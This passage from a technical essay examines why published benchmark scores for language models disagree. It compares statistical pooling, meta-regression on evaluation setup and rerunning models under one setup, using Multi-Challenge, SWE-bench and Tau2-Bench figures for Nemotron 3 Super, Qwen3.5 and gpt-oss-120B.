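All the estimates lie within 0.6 points of each other, less than a fifth of one AIME question. The 95% intervals are 2 to 9 points wide, and most of that difference comes from each method's assumptions about unmeasured errors. Median statistics makes the weakest assumptions and is the only method that stops at 75%.

### Two versions of one test

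For some pairs of scores, no method in the table gives a useful result. One such pair is the Multi-Challenge scores for gpt-oss-120B mentioned earlier, 58.29 from NVIDIA and 45.34 from the benchmark's owner, Scale AI. The median of two scores is their midpoint, 51.8, and their range has 50% coverage. The 95% *t* interval runs from −30 to 134, which includes every possible score.

Adding error bars would only help the analyst judge whether chance explains the gap between the scores. If both scores had a standard error of 3 points, *Q* would be 9.3 and the *p*-value 0.002, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. The Birge ratio and the random-effects model would then both give 51.8 with a standard error of 6.5, which is half the gap. For two equally precise scores that clearly disagree, both methods always give the midpoint with a standard error of half the gap, so they add nothing to the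 two original numbers.

According to Chang and colleagues, Scale AI replaced the judge (the language model that grades the answers) and changed 54 of the questions on 3 February 2026. The score of 45.34 comes from the revised leaderboard. If the 58.29 comes from the earlier version, the two scores belong to different tests, and their average doesn't describe the model's performance on either test.

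The revision may not account for the whole gap. NVIDIA's own model, Nemotron 3 Super, scored 55.2 on Multi-Challenge in NVIDIA's report and 50.7 in Chang and colleagues' tests, a drop of 4.5 points compared with 13 for gpt-oss-120B. Part of the remaining difference could come from the settings used for OpenAI's model, such as its reasoning effort. Comparing both sets of transcripts could show whether it does. Chang and colleagues used only the score from the revised version of the test, the version they were running.

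### Regression on the setup

If evaluators record their setups, an analyst can estimate how much each choice matters and adjust for it. The random-effects model gains a term for the recorded features:

*x*ᵢ = μ + β*z*ᵢ + *u*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ.

Here *z*ᵢ might be 1 if evaluator *i* used a certain harness and 0 otherwise, and β is the number of points that harness adds. Meta-analysts call this meta-regression. The pooled score then applies to a stated setup instead of an unspecified mixture of setups.

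*Nemotron 3 Super* contains a small dataset of the right kind. It gives SWE-bench scores for two models with three agent programs:

| Agent program | Nemotron 3 Super | Qwen3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 60.5 | 66.4 |
| OpenCode | 59.2 | 67.4 |
| Codex | 53.7 | 61.2 |

Codex scores are lower than OpenHands scores by 6.7 points for one model and 5.2 for the other. An analyst could therefore add about 6 points to a Codex score before comparing it with an OpenHands score. OpenCode makes little difference to either model. The pooled estimates from the last subsection would treat these differences as unexplained scatter.

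The regression can adjust only for features that someone recorded. Chang and colleagues report that Alibaba's own score for Qwen3.5-122B on SWE-bench Verified is 72.0, which is higher than the model's score with any of the three programs. Some difference in setup other than the program must matter too.

The approach also needs far more results than most models have. With three AIME scores from three organisations, a regression with one coefficient for each difference in setup would fit the scores perfectly and leave no data to estimate its error. Rohde and colleagues had 195 results and twelve recorded features, which became 29 coefficients. Even so, the features explained only 33% of the variance between studies and 30% of the variance within them.

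One could estimate the effect of a harness on a hundred models and apply that estimate to the next model. That works if the effect is similar for all of them, as it was for Codex. It fails for the three MMLU programs described earlier, where the same scoring rule lowered some models' scores and raised another's.

A cruder way to use setup information is to exclude results that don't match. In one of their checks, Lin and Lin dropped 38 of their 148 benchmarks because developers had reported scores under conflicting protocols. They still had enough benchmarks after losing a quarter of them, but an analyst with three scores for one model usually needs all three.

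### Rerunning under one setup

The last alternative is to set the published scores aside and run the models again. An evaluator who controls the setup can compare models without the differences that the other methods try to estimate. Chang and colleagues did this for four models, including Nemotron 3 Super, so their results can be set beside NVIDIA's own:

| Benchmark | NVIDIA's score | Amazon's rerun | Difference |
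|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 25 | 90.2 | 89.1 | −1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 60.5 | 59.2 | −1.3 |
| GPQA | 79.2 | 75.9 | −3.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 78.7 | 71.6 | −7.1 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecoms | 64.4 | 72.4 | +8.0 |
| Tau2-Bench, retail | 62.8 | 86.4 | +23.6 |
| Tau2-Bench, airline | 56.3 | 86.0 | +29.7 |

The first two rows agree closely. The last two are far apart, and one likely reason is the simulated customer. Amazon used Claude Sonnet 5 for that role, but NVIDIA didn't say in its report what it used.

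Mixing the two sources can reverse a comparison. On the airline tasks, Chang and colleagues' main table lists 86.0 for Nemotron 3 Super, from their own rerun, and 66.0 for Qwen3.5-122B, copied from NVIDIA, so Nemotron appears to be 20 points better. In NVIDIA's report, Qwen3.5 is ahead by almost 10 points, 66.0 to 56.3. Chang and colleagues warn that the copied columns don't come from a common setup, and they highlight the best scores only among the four models they tested themselves.

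Qwen3.5 has only one airline score in the table, so no pooling rule would have detected the error of comparing it with a score from a different setup. Rerunning Qwen3.5 with Claude Sonnet 5 as the customer would settle which model does better under that setup.

A rerun still measures performance under one setup, but that setup is known and is the same for every model compared. Red Hat also used a single setup to compare the original Qwen3.5 with its compressed version. They scored 92.92 and 91.66 on AIME 25, a gap of 1.3 points, much smaller than the 3.4-point gap between organisations testing the same uncompressed model. Any bias in Red Hat's setup that affects both versions equally cancels out in the difference, but some of the difference may still be due to chance. If Red Hat made eight runs, the gap is three answers out of 240.

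Repeated runs are much more expensive on some benchmarks than on others. Sixty-four runs of AIME 25 require 1,920 answers and bring the run-to-run error below 0.7 points. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research with 1,266 questions, Chang and colleagues estimate that a single pass makes about 100,000 calls to search and page-reading services, which cost a few hundred dollars at list prices on top of the computing. Their web results are also comparable only within one testing period, because the pages the agent reads keep changing. To compare a new model with last year's, an evaluator therefore has to test both in the same period, which is possible only while the older model is still available.
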